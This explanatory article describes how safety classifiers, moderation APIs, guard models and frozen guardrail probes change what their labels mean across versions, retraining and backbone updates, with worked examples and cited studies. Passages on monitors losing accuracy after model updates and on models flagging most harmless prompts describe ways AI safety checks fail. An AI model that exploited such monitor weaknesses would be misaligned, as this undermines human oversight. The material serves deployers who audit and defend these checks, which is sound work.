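# How the meaning of an AI model's safety labels changes across versions and retraining

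## How a score becomes a safety label

Safety labels are the words and flags an AI model returns to describe how dangerous, objectionable or certain something is, such as "flagged", "high risk", "likely" or "uncertain". Companies use them to screen social media posts, check what people type into a chatbot and what it answers, and pick out cases for a person to review. Often a program acts on the label without anyone checking it. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, estimates the cost of moderating a platform with a billion posts a month. On a platform that size, a change of one percentage point in the share of posts labeled "high risk" is a change of ten million posts a month.

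Vendors often retrain the models behind the labels, fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller, targeted set of examples) or replace them outright. The labels usually keep their names but may come to cover different cases, a change called label drift. The deployer, the company that builds the model into its product, may have no warning. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, counts vendors' model updates among the changes that can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to the product's own code.

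### From score to action

A safety classifier is a model trained to sort content into harmful and harmless. It gives each message on its way to a chatbot a score, a number that rises with the evidence of harm. The label depends on where the score falls relative to a cutoff, which is a point on the score scale where one label changes to the next. The deployer's system then follows a downstream rule for that label, such as blocking the message, sending it to a person, or letting it through.

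A sample response in *Moderation & Guardrailing*, from the French AI company Mistral, shows all of these steps. A message scores 0.3 for sexual content, above the cutoff of 0.1, so the system marks that category as violated and blocks the request. The same message scores 0.05 for self-harm, below the cutoff of 0.1, so the system does not mark that category as violated.

In symbols, version $v$ of a model gives label $k$ to case $x$ when

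$$c_{k-1} \le s_v(x) < c_k$$

where $s_v(x)$ is the score that version $v$ computes for the case, and $c_{k-1}$ and $c_k$ are the cutoffs below and above label $k$. So a message can change its label because $s_v(x)$ changed or because a cutoff did. Had Mistral's cutoff for sexual content stood at 0.4, the message with a score of 0.3 would have gone through, with the same model and the same score.

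OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, and a developer on its forum, replying to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, listed one input's scores under the old and new models. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A deployer who blocked anything above 0.4 in either category would have kept blocking this input for harassment but stopped blocking it for graphic violence. One input doesn't show the average shift. A new version can also move the whole scale, reorder the cases on it, or stop distinguishing between some of them. OpenAI presented the new scores as probabilities and expected thresholds set on one model to "work very similarly" on later ones. It is more cautious in its current guide, *Moderation*, which says that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and that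 rules built on the scores may need recalibration.

Rules written in labels rather than numbers can also change in effect. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for the filters on its Gemini models, describes four labels, from "negligible" to "high". A customer can choose to block only "high", "medium" and above, or "low" and above, but Google sets the score at which each label begins. If "high" began at a lower score, a customer who blocks only "high" would block more without changing the setting. Google doesn't change the filter for a model version after releasing it, but may change it for a later version, so customers face this risk when they upgrade.

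### Where the cutoffs are, and where nobody wrote them down

Safety classifiers return flags and scores, and use a numerical cutoff that the deployer can't always see. Mistral lets customers set their own cutoffs, and chose its defaults for the best performance on an internal test set. OpenAI returns the flags and scores without the cutoffs. In its example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence with a score of 0.38. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user reported a flag for violence at only 0.35. If the same version scored both images, the cutoff for violence is at or below 0.35 and the cutoff for graphic violence is above 0.38. An implied cutoff is one inferred in this way from which cases get which label.

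Google's sample outputs place one cutoff within a narrower range. Google scores both the probability of harm and severity, which is how bad the content would be if it were harmful. In the samples, a severity score of 0.19 is labeled "negligible", 0.28 is "low", and 0.31 and 0.43 are both "medium". If the samples share one set of cutoffs, the cutoff between "low" and "medium" seems to lie between 0.28 and 0.31.

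Published accuracy figures don't show which cutoff is in use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one figure per category, from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible cutoffs.

General-purpose chat models can also produce graded ratings on request. Anthropic gives developers a prompt for having Claude rate a message from "0 - No risk" to "3 - High risk", and suggests blocking high-risk messages automatically and sending users with many medium-risk messages to human review. Claude rates a threat of violence high and a warning that 5G cellphones are being used to control people medium. No number in the prompt or elsewhere in the system separates the two levels, so the cutoff depends on the model's behaviour.

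The third kind of label is an uncertainty word in free text, as when a model writes that two drugs are "unlikely" to interact or that a mushroom is "probably" edible. These words don't come from a fixed list, and often a person rather than a program decides how to act on them. To find out what probability "probably" stands for, someone has to collect many statements that contain the word and count how many turn out to be true.

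Ratings and yes-or-no judgments allow more direct ways to measure the hidden score. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and took as the score the log-odds between the two answer words, which measures how much more probable the model made one word than the other. The score is far more informative than the answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, while its score still varied from text to text. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only the models' answers. It asked models whether a given tool suits a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and computed by rule how strong the case for "yes" was, with zero as the correct boundary. It then estimated the point where each model says "yes" half the time. One release of Mistral-Small-24B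 came out at +2.18, meaning it said "yes" too rarely, and another at −1.10, meaning it said "yes" too readily. The exact values are unreliable, since for many models the point comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data, but the difference in sign is hard to dismiss.

An implied cutoff also depends on the prompt. One of Laubrock's models answered "AI" for 89% of the chat messages or for none of them, depending on which option the question named first. In Anthropic's guide, the comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" passes moderation when the prompt only lists "Specialized Advice" as an unsafe category, and fails once the prompt defines that category to include financial advice. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on fixed sets of requests under different system prompts, which are a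 deployer's standing instructions to a model. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, while their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones changed much less. Refusing isn't quite the same as labelling, but both depend on a cutoff. So for a general model, $v$ has to stand for the model and its prompt together. A deployer who rewrites the prompt has made a new version, even if the vendor changed nothing.

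### One thousand messages, two versions

In a constructed example of these error rates, human reviewers judge 100 of 1,000 messages harmful and 900 harmless, and their verdicts stay fixed. Version A labels 80 of the harmful messages and 90 of the harmless ones "high risk". Its successor, version B, gives the same label to 60 harmful and 18 harmless messages.

The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that do not get the adverse label, which is 20% for version A and 40% for version B. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that do get it, which is 10% for A and 2% for B. Precision is the share of adverse labels that are correct. Version A returns "high risk" 170 times, and 80 of those labels are correct (47%). Version B returns it 78 times, and 60 are correct (77%).

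| | Version A, 100 harmful | Version B, 100 harmful | Version A, 20 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages labelled "high risk" | 80 | 60 | 16 |
| Harmless messages labelled "high risk" | 90 | 18 | 98 |
| All "high risk" labels | 170 | 78 | 114 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Precision | 47% | 77% | 14% |

Suppose the deployer's rule blocks every "high risk" message. After the switch from A to B, the same rule blocks 72 fewer harmless messages and lets through 20 more harmful ones. Version B's labels are right more often, but B is the better choice only if one missed harmful message does less damage than 3.6 wrongly blocked harmless ones.

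We can tell this is label drift because both versions scored the same messages. At least 92 of these 1,000 messages lost the label "high risk". The number whose label changed may be larger, because B may have given that label to some messages that A passed, and only a message-by-message comparison would show how many changed. Deployers can detect drift with an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with fixed human labels that each new version scores again.

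Real models differ by more than A and B do. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave language models the same items, about half of them harmful, and the same instruction to flag or not flag. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. These are different model families, not successive versions, but a deployer who swapped one for the other would still receive a label called "flag".

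Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the messages it scores at 0.7 are harmful. If version A gave all 170 messages it labels "high risk" a score of 0.47, those scores would be calibrated on this set. Scores of 0.9 would be badly overconfident, but the labels would be the same. A well-calibrated model can still have a poor cutoff. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. Good sorting doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, gave less reliable confidence estimates. Hu was also able to cut the models' calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6 by rescaling each model's scores with a single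 number, without changing any flags.

### The same model on a different mix

Go back to version A and leave it alone. This time only 20 of the 1,000 messages are harmful, perhaps because a group of abusive users has left. With the same miss and false-alarm rates, version A labels 16 harmful messages and 98 harmless ones "high risk", and its precision falls from 47% to 14%. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of messages that are harmful, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate,

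$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

Only $\pi$ changed. Calibration also gets worse, since a score of 0.47 now corresponds to a 14% chance of harm. In medical imaging, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) likewise found that calibration error generally grew as the share of positive cases moved away from the share in the development data, and that decision rules tuned on the development data did not carry over.

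Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how large this effect can get in financial data. Their detector looked for economic announcements in the price movements of stock-index futures, and they checked its detections against official calendars. In a pool of dates where every candidate was a real announcement, none of the detections were false. In a second pool, where 82% of candidates were real, 9% of detections were false, and in a third, where about 10% were real, 82% were false. Averaging the precision from the first two pools would predict 95.5% for the third, but the measured precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% given by the formula above. For the same reason, precision figures from vendors may not carry over to a deployer's traffic. Mistral reports precision between 0.8 and 1.0 on its internal test set, and a deployer whose traffic contains far less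 harm than that set should expect less.

The error rates carry over only if the harmful and harmless cases stay the same in kind, which is not guaranteed. The detector that Huang and colleagues studied caught 90% of the announcements in the pool with no false candidates and about two thirds in the other two pools. On a chat platform, a new game whose players talk cheerfully about killing each other could raise an unchanged model's false-alarm rate. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) distinguishes changes in how common each kind of case is, in the inputs, and in the true labels, as when a platform rewrites its policy and last year's acceptable joke becomes a violation. In label drift, by contrast, the model's verdicts change while the cases and their true labels stay the same.

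So a drop in the number of "high risk" labels, or in the share of them that are correct, isn't enough to show that the label changed meaning. The meaning can also change while the count stays steady. If a deployer switched from version A to version B just as the harmful share of messages rose from 10% to about 26%, the system would still return 170 "high risk" labels per thousand messages, but the share of harmful messages it missed would double.

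## How retraining and fine-tuning move the cutoffs of safety classifiers

The best-documented case of label drift comes from Perspective, a Google service, now closing, that scores comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2020, researchers used it to build RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, split each one into a prompt and a continuation, and counted a part as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Other researchers later used the collection to test whether language models write toxic text. The dataset kept its original scores while Google continued to retrain the model.

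Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues reran the same texts through Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). With the cutoff still at 0.5, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts lost the label and 232 gained it.

More than 40 prompts left the toxic class for every one that entered it. This looks like a general drop in scores, since retraining that mainly reshuffled the texts should have moved a fair number across the cutoff in each direction. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Among full sentences, the number in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000, while the number in the bottom quarter rose from 25,000 to 48,600. Perspective's scores for attributes other than toxicity shifted by different amounts. The distribution of "threat" scores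 moved about four times as far as that of "flirtation" scores.

Pozzobon and colleagues compared the versions' scores only with each other, so the results don't show which version was right. Google retrains the model partly to correct weaknesses and biases, so many of the lost labels may have been false alarms. Checking this would require new human labels.

The shift distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 models at the time, scored each model's outputs only once, when the model joined, so models that joined at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, when HELM had been running for less than six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd (first place being the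 least toxic) because its toxic share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its toxic share stayed at 0.101.

Mixing old and new scores also distorts test results. The usual test gives a model toxic and non-toxic prompts and reports the results separately for each group. Researchers often sorted the prompts by their published 2020 scores but scored the model's output with the version of Perspective running at the time. When Pozzobon and colleagues sorted the prompts by current scores as well, the models scored as more toxic, especially on the toxic prompts. This is probably because the prompts that lost the toxic label were the mildest in their group, so the remaining ones were more toxic on average.

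Google ran a mailing list for changes to Perspective, but told users that it couldn't announce every model update and that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the size of the score shifts they measured. When they rescored the same outputs from one method for making models less toxic, published only months before their study, its main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

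### What OpenAI has promised about its scores

OpenAI promised developers in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models".

That promise is compatible with the recalibration warning in OpenAI's current guide. If OpenAI calibrates every later model as it did the 2024 one, scores will keep roughly the same meaning on average, but two well-calibrated models can still give the same message different scores, such as 0.3 and 0.8. The promise seems untested so far, since in June 2026 OpenAI still described the September 2024 model as its Moderation API model.

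Deployers who act on the flags rather than the scores are arguably worse off, because they can't see the cutoffs. When OpenAI releases a new model, it could keep the same cutoffs and let the flagged content change, or move the cutoffs to keep the flagged content roughly the same. A deployer who stored only the flags couldn't tell which had happened, but one who also stored the scores could at least compare the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score before and after the change.

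Scores can also go wrong by accident. According to OpenAI's incident report *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023), the service began returning incorrect scores on September 19, 2023, affecting both ChatGPT and outside developers. OpenAI restored an earlier working version the next day, about 31 hours after its first notice. It didn't disclose whether the scores were too high or too low, so a deployer rechecking decisions made during the incident wouldn't have known whether to look for wrongly blocked messages or harmful ones that got through.

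### How further training moves a decision

A vendor can cause all of these shifts without touching a cutoff, and without any instruction to the model to be stricter or more lenient. One way is to change the mix of training examples. A classifier that fits its training data well gives a message $x$ the log-odds

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid\text{harmful})}{p(x\mid\text{harmless})} + \log\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}$$

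where $\pi_t$ is the harmful share of the training set. The first term on the right measures how much more typical the message is of harmful examples than of harmless ones. The second depends only on the mix.

Suppose half of the original training set is harmful, so the second term, the log of the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, is zero, and a certain message has log-odds of 2.2, or a score of 0.9. The vendor then retrains on a set in which one example in ten is harmful, perhaps to match live traffic better. The second term falls to $\log(1/9)$, about −2.2, and the same message now scores 0.5. Every message that used to score between 0.5 and 0.9 now falls below a cutoff of 0.5 and loses its label, although the evidence in each message counts exactly as much as before.

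The shift happens gradually during training. Each harmful example pushes scores up and each harmless one pushes them down, with a larger push when the score is further from the right answer. With nine harmless examples for every harmful one, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones until the average score is about 0.1. Fine-tuning often stops before the average gets that far, so the formula predicts the direction of the shift better than its size.

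New training examples can have a similar effect even if the mix stays the same. Suppose users complain that the classifier flags the question "How do I kill a Python process?", and the vendor adds a few hundred such questions to the training set, marked harmless. Retraining lowers their scores. If it does so by giving less weight to the word "kill", some real threats will score lower too, because the model uses the same features to score all messages. Threats that were just above the cutoff will then lose the label. New harmful examples can likewise raise the scores of innocent messages.

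Training can also change how confident the model is. Suppose further training doubles every log-odds value. A message with log-odds of 1.5 goes from a score of 0.82 to 0.95. A deployer who blocks anything above 0.9 will start blocking it, while one who blocks anything above 0.5 will block the same messages as before, because a score of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0 and doubling a number doesn't change its sign. (This is also why Hu could rescale the models' scores without changing any flags.) So the same update may disrupt one deployer and not another, depending on their cutoffs.

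In the simplest setup, a general-purpose chat model answers a yes-or-no question with whichever answer has the higher probability, so anything that makes one answer more probable shifts the decision. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. Hu tested a descendant, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which its developers made by training Llama-3.1-8B further to reason before it answers. It flagged about 17% of the harmless items and missed 21% of the harmful ones. For 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, those rates would mean about 855 flags from the original and 228 from its descendant.

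The distilled version also seems to have been much better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, so a moved cutoff doesn't explain the whole change. The original hardly distinguished between them, flagging 92% of harmful items and 85% of harmless ones, while the distilled version flagged 79% and 17%. The distilled version also wrote out its reasoning before deciding, which the original didn't do, and Hu ran it only once.

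Part of the original model's strictness came from a preference for the letter A. In Hu's test, the model answered "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to leave it alone. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts. When Hu swapped the two letters, the model flagged 33% of them. Training that only weakened a model's preference for the letter A could therefore look like a large change in its safety policy.

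Fine-tuning can instead make a dedicated safety classifier flag more harmless prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes several rounds of further training on Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta. The original model flagged 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and one fine-tuned version flagged 37.3%. A version whose training set included additional harmless examples still flagged 29.6%. The rate fell to 13.3% in a version trained with further examples and a distillation term, which penalises the new model when its verdict probabilities differ from the old model's. The researchers seem to have set a new cutoff for each version, so even a deployer who adjusts the cutoff after fine-tuning may find that the label covers harmless requests the old version let through.

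### When the model underneath changes

A vendor can also shift a classifier's labels without retraining the classifier. A language model turns each message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Some vendors train a small classifier on these embeddings, which takes much less compute than running a second language model. The classifier multiplies the embedding $z$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result into a probability of harm. If the vendor then updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the classifier applies the same $w$ and $b$ to a different embedding of the same message.

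Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by training classifiers on embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and then adding random noise to the embeddings. The classifiers' AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of errors had a confidence above 0.8.

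The confidence survives because of how the classifier computes it. If $\varepsilon$ is the change in the embedding, the classifier's result becomes

$$w\cdot(z+\varepsilon)+b = (w\cdot z+b) + w\cdot\varepsilon$$

Suppose the original result for a harmless comment was −3, which means the classifier was 95% confident that it was harmless. If the noise adds 6, the result is +3, and the classifier is now 95% confident that the comment is toxic. Confidence depends only on the result's distance from zero. The noise often changes the result's sign, but it doesn't tend to bring the result closer to zero. The calculation also doesn't check whether the embedding came from a different model. A deployer who watches only the average confidence could therefore easily miss the failure.

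Still, the noise in this simulation was large. Each embedding had a length of 1, and noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates adds up to a length of about 0.6. The noise was also random for each comment, whereas a real update probably moves similar comments in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently. They also found the classifier more fragile on an instruction-tuned model than on a base model. They attribute this to alignment training, but the two models also differed in size (4 billion parameters against 0.6 billion).

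Experiments on actual model changes have found less dramatic effects. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained small classifiers on two open models, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Results also varied widely by task. Classifiers that detect personal data lost that much in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for those that separate unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. Retraining the classifiers on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the embeddings, but the classifiers' old weights no longer pointed in the right direction.

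AUC does not measure how a classifier performs at a particular cutoff, but a deployer has to use one. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each classifier's cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version while keeping the classifier and cutoff unchanged. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

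The largest increase came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned version. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 40% to 79%. A later update of the instruction-tuned model, from version 0.1 to version 0.2, had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37% and false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier level. The AUC changed by less than 0.006 in both cases and by no more than that in any of the 18 tests, so a deployer who checked only the AUC would have approved both updates.

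If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a cutoff that flags 1% of them lies 2.3 standard deviations above their average. If every score, harmful and harmless alike, then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same cutoff flags 15% of harmless prompts, but the AUC doesn't change. Real updates seem to shift scores in roughly this way, though they also stretch or compress them. In 63 comparisons, Shire and Kim used the new average and spread of the harmless scores to account for the change in the false-alarm rate, and came within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. With the average alone, they did so in 73%.

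The kind of training also affects how far a classifier's false-alarm rate moves. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After the general training, the frozen classifier's false-alarm rate was typically off its target by a factor of about 1.5, depending on which layer of the model the classifier read. After the safety training, it was off by a factor of about 5 to 10. A third dataset, also about safety, produced an even larger shift, but that dataset overlapped with the test prompts. These results come from only one model, but they suggest that an update intended to make a model safer can be especially disruptive to a safety classifier that reads it.

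None of Shire and Kim's 18 classifiers would count as having failed by Duan's criteria, which is hard to reconcile with Duan's results for fine-tuning. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Shire and Kim trained each classifier on about five times as many examples, used the layer that worked best, and averaged the embedding over many words, while Duan used only the last word's embedding. Most of the updates Shire and Kim studied were also public releases rather than small fine-tuning runs.

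The choice of test prompts can hide a shift too. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, two small Microsoft models, the false-alarm rate rose by about a sixth on ordinary harmless prompts but more than doubled on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

### Successive versions of the same guard model

Guard models are language models that vendors train to judge whether a message or an answer is safe. The most useful comparison across versions is in *Poly-Guard*, by Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They took more than 150 safety policies, from social media rules to the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and used language models to write examples that break each rule and similar ones that comply with it. They then tested 19 guard models, including four generations of Llama Guard, on these examples.

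| Llama Guard version | Miss rate, social media messaging | Miss rate, GDPR | Miss rate, law | False-alarm rate, law (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 90% | 94% | 2% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 13% | 92% |
| 3 (8B) | 51% | 76% | 51% | 73% |
| 4 | 45% | 97% | 34% | 67% |

The last column is a calculation from the two figures that Kang and colleagues give for each domain: recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and F1, which combines recall with precision. If a domain has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the false-alarm rate is

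$$f = \frac{2R}{F_1} - 1 - R$$

with $R$ for recall. These values are rough. For one of the other guard models, the same formula gives impossible rates in two other domains, perhaps because the items there aren't evenly balanced.

Each version of Llama Guard missed fewer harmful social media messages than the one before. On GDPR items, the miss rate fell from 94% in version 1 to 13% in version 2, but it rose again over the next two versions, and Llama Guard 4 missed more than the original had. The miss rate can mislead on its own, because it doesn't count harmless items that are wrongly flagged. Version 1 flagged almost nothing on the GDPR items. Version 2 seems to have flagged about nine in ten of the harmless ones as well as most of the harmful ones, so its "unsafe" label carried hardly any information about which legal requests were harmful.

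Averages can hide such reversals. On items based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 score rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. But the score for hate speech peaked at 0.78 in the third version and fell to 0.73 in the fourth. A deployer who mainly cares about hate speech would have ended up with a slightly worse classifier after an upgrade that looked good overall.

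Two other series in the comparison changed even more abruptly. The first version of MDJudge, a guard model from the research group OpenSafetyLab, missed 95% of harmful GDPR items, and the second missed 15%. OpenAI's older moderation model missed almost all the harmful cybersecurity items, and its successor missed 53%. The successor had two new categories for instructions on how to commit crimes, which probably explains much of the difference. A deployer who blocks everything that OpenAI flags would have started blocking a broader range of content without changing anything.

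Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparison because Meta had changed the list of hazard categories as well as the model. With both changed, the error rates can't show how much of the difference comes from a moved cutoff and how much from a new definition of "unsafe". This matters to deployers because adjusting a cutoff can't restore a category that the vendor has dropped.

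The rates also depend heavily on the test items. On Hu's items, Llama Guard 3 had a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 35% at its default settings, far better than its results on the law items. There seem to be no comparable figures for successive versions of Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian or Alibaba's Qwen guard models. Kang and colleagues tested two ShieldGemma models and two Granite Guardian models, but the models in each pair differ in size rather than generation.

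Qwen3Guard gives deployers an explicit choice between two cutoffs. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model can label a message "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe and loose mode treats them as safe, so a deployer can change how much gets blocked without changing the model. The report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A deployer has to choose one mode for all traffic, so they will probably get somewhat worse results.

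## Three ways a rating scale changes when the model is replaced

If a new version flags fewer messages than the old one, it may have lowered every score by the same amount, ranked the messages differently, or stopped telling them apart. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, proposed a formula that separates these changes. They tested it on LLM judges, which are language models that rate texts on a numerical scale. In their formula, version $v$ of a judge gives case $x$ the score

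$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v\cdot z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of numbers for how well the case does on each criterion, such as the soundness and novelty of a research proposal. The weights $w_v$ set how much each criterion counts, and $w_v\cdot z(x)$ is the weighted sum. The version adds the same offset $b_v$ to this sum for every case. The function $g_v$ turns the total into a score on the judge's scale, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

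The formula resembles the one for a classifier trained on embeddings, but researchers can't observe $z(x)$ here, so they can't calculate the weights. They have to infer the kind of change from the pattern of scores.

### Five messages and three new versions

Suppose a judge rates messages for risk by scoring them from 0 to 10 on two criteria, how violent the wording is and how concrete the plan to hurt someone is. The old version gives each criterion a weight of 0.5, has an offset of zero, and uses the total as the rating. The deployer treats any message rated 6 or higher as "high risk". The last three columns show the effects of changing $b$, $w$ and $g$ separately.

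| Message | Wording | Plan | Old version | Origin change ($b$) | Order change ($w$) | Resolution change ($g$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to shoot a named colleague on Friday | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Calm note on when a named woman gets home alone | 4 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Rant that a whole group deserves a beating | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Bloody scene from a horror story | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 6 |
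| Question about sharpening a kitchen knife | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6 |

In the origin change, the offset falls from 0 to −1.5, which lowers every rating by 1.5. The calm note and the rant lose the label "high risk". The order of the messages stays the same, and a deployer can restore the old labels exactly by lowering the cutoff to 4.5.

In the order change, the new version weights wording at 0.8 and the plan at 0.2. The calm note loses the "high risk" label and the horror scene gains it. There are still three "high risk" messages, so a deployer who only counts labels wouldn't notice the change. No cutoff restores the old labels, because any cutoff low enough to include the note also includes the horror scene.

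Zhang and Yang prove a general version of this. If the new weights aren't a multiple of the old ones, and the cases are varied enough, some pairs of cases switch order, and no conversion of old scores into new ones can get every pair right. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number stretches the scale, as doubling the log-odds does, but keeps the order.

In the resolution change, the weights and the offset stay the same but $g$ becomes almost flat. The new version multiplies the total by 0.1, adds 5.5 and rounds to a whole number. The totals run from 2 to 9, so the ratings before rounding run from 5.7 to 6.4, and all five messages are rated 6. Even the question about the kitchen knife is now labeled "high risk". If the version had added 4.5 instead, every message would be rated 5 and none would get the label. Because the five messages share one rating, any cutoff the deployer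 picks will flag all of them or none.

A score can be well calibrated and still be useless. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes the extreme case of a model that predicts the base rate for every answer. If a tenth of all messages are harmful and a classifier gives each one a score of 0.1, its calibration is perfect, but the score can't help anyone decide which messages to block.

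### Three real replacements

Zhang and Yang looked for these patterns in three pairs of open models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. They used a fixed revision of each model, so no vendor could change it during the study. The Qwen and Mistral pairs kept the same number of parameters, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion.

The judges rated 348 research proposals taken from machine learning conference submissions between 2022 and 2026. Each proposal had soundness scores from human reviewers and a list of defects that reviewers had verified. An anchor set of 48 proposals contained 12 clean ones, 12 flawed ones and 24 unsorted ones. The other 300 formed the wider pool. Before each of six stages, Zhang and Yang froze the prompts, the analysis code and the rules for interpreting the results. They later logged 17 amendments.

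A high rating is good here, so a stricter judge gives lower ratings. The table measures shifts in standard deviations of the ratings.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchor set | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the wider pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Distance between clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
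| Pairs of pool proposals with equal ratings | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Qwen comes closest to a pure origin change. The shift was about the same size in the anchor set and the pool, and the new version was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike. The old version had underrated clean proposals, and the new one separated them from flawed ones better, so the extra leniency didn't reflect less accurate rating.

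Even so, some proposals changed rank. Zhang and Yang compared the top 30% of proposals chosen by each version, as a conference or an automated research system might select them. Part of the selection changes whenever the same model rates everything twice, because its output is partly random. Replacing the old Qwen with the new one changed 12 percentage points more of the selection than rerunning the same model did.

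For Gemma the excess was 35 points. The average shift is a poor summary of the change because the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of the pool that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. A steeper scale could produce that pattern without any reordering, so the rankings are better evidence of reordering. On a measure where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, two runs of the old Gemma agreed at 0.70 and two runs of the new one at 0.82, but the old and new versions agreed at only 0.51.

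The reordering seems to have been an improvement. Gemma 4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the human soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. A deployer who upgraded would have had a better judge, but many of the proposals in the top 30% would have changed.

The choice of anchors can also mislead, as it did with Gemma. The new version looked clearly stricter on the anchor set, but the shift in the pool was small enough to be chance. This is probably because Zhang and Yang had picked a quarter of the anchors for their flaws, and the new version had become stricter specifically on flawed proposals.

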